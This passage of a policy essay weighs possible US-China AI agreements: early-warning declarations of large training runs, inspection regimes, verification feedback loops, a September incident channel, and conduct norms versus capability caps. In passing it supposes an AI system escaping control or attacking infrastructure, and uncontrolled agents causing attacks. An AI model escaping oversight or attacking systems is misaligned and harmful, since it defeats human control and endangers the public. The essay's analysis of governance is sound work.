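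The least demanding of the four arrangements is an early-warning agreement. In Daley's example, each country declares in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and allows the other limited monitoring of it. Neither country promises to stop at any level of capability. This conduct norm has a technology-specific trigger, so the threshold would need regular revision. It is meant to reduce surprise, because a government that suddenly discovers a rival's breakthrough may respond with a dangerous emergency effort of its own.

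Daley thinks this bargain is plausible if both countries expect the competition to continue and neither expects a small lead to become permanent. If the leading country believes it is about to win permanently, it has no reason to warn anyone.

| Arrangement | Why each side might believe the result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual inspection | Its own inspectors collected the evidence | Visits expose military and commercial secrets |
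| International agency | Both sides help run it and see the same report | It takes years to build, and either side may block it |
| Jointly examined hardware | Its own engineers tested the devices | The devices are at the pilot stage and can't judge the purpose of research |
| Early warning | Declarations can be compared with chip counts | A leader that expects to win has little reason to join |

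An early-warning bargain would still need one of the other methods to check the declarations, and all of them could run into what Daley calls a feedback loop. A government that fears spying limits what inspectors may see. This leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, and opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI may make this worse because, although it helps inspectors find breaches, it also helps them infer secrets from harmless-looking records. A country also has to consider what future systems might learn from records it hands over today.

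Daley suggests designing each check so that the inspected side can confirm exactly what it revealed, and testing the methods jointly before negotiators take firm positions. The problem would remain, but governments could at least argue about measured leaks and error rates. An international group of scientists spent two decades on such work for nuclear tests, but governments can hardly wait that long to set AI policy.

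### The September channel and the argument about the lead

So far the two governments have agreed to less than any of these arrangements. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. A channel lets one government warn the other that an AI system has escaped or attacked something, but does not let either check what the other's developers are doing.

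The New Indian Express gives a reason to value sharing incident data across borders. In the two-player model it describes, greater fear of a catastrophe stops a follower from racing past a paused leader, but cutting the follower's chip supply does not. Shared evidence of dangerous incidents might increase that fear. The newspaper criticizes Amodei's September essay for giving three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

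Amodei proposes four levels of agreement with China, the last of which is a full pause. But he also wants tighter chip controls and action against Chinese companies that copy American models through distillation. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, called the plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The complaint serves Beijing's interests, but the tension is real. China would be accepting a speed limit designed by a competitor that meant to stay ahead, and would have little reason to consider the verifier neutral if China had no part in choosing it.

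American opponents have the opposite fear, that restraint would give China the lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". The strength of this argument depends on the rule. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and Chinese developers never wait. If each day of waiting shortened the lead by a day, a 60-day wait for each new model would use it up in four generations, and a 14-day wait in about 17. The lead would probably last longer than that, because other work continues during a wait. A duty to report incidents would cause almost no delay.

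The argument is therefore strong against a long pause by the United States alone, but weak against most reporting rules. It is also weaker against an agreement that binds China, if Washington can tell whether China is complying.

### Whether conduct norms cross borders more easily

Conduct norms have an advantage over capability ceilings in negotiations because countries can agree to them without settling who is ahead. A ceiling near today's frontier would stop the leader from moving further ahead, and a ceiling below it would require the leader to give up some of its existing capability. A rule that neither country's AI agents may break into the other's hospitals or power stations would let the leader keep its capabilities and continue to develop them.

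Conduct norms are not generally easier to verify than caps on very large training runs. A waiting period, unlike such a cap, requires inspectors to read research plans and question staff. These methods are useful within one country, but a Chinese or American researcher who described secret work to the other country's inspectors might face prosecution for espionage. A waiting period may therefore be harder to extend to China than a cap, even though it demands less restraint.

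The norms most likely to hold across borders are those whose breaches harm someone who can notice. The 2015 agreement against stealing trade secrets worked this way for a time. A ban on AI-assisted attacks could work the same way, though investigators would have to establish whether a government, a company or an uncontrolled agent was responsible. Advance notice of large training runs is somewhat harder to check, but each side could gather some evidence itself from power use and chip counts.

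China and the United States could still adopt waiting periods through separate national laws, each with its own inspectors. Developers in each country could then trust that their domestic rivals were waiting. Neither government would have much proof that developers in the other country were waiting, so each would probably pass such a law only if it wanted its own developers to wait regardless.
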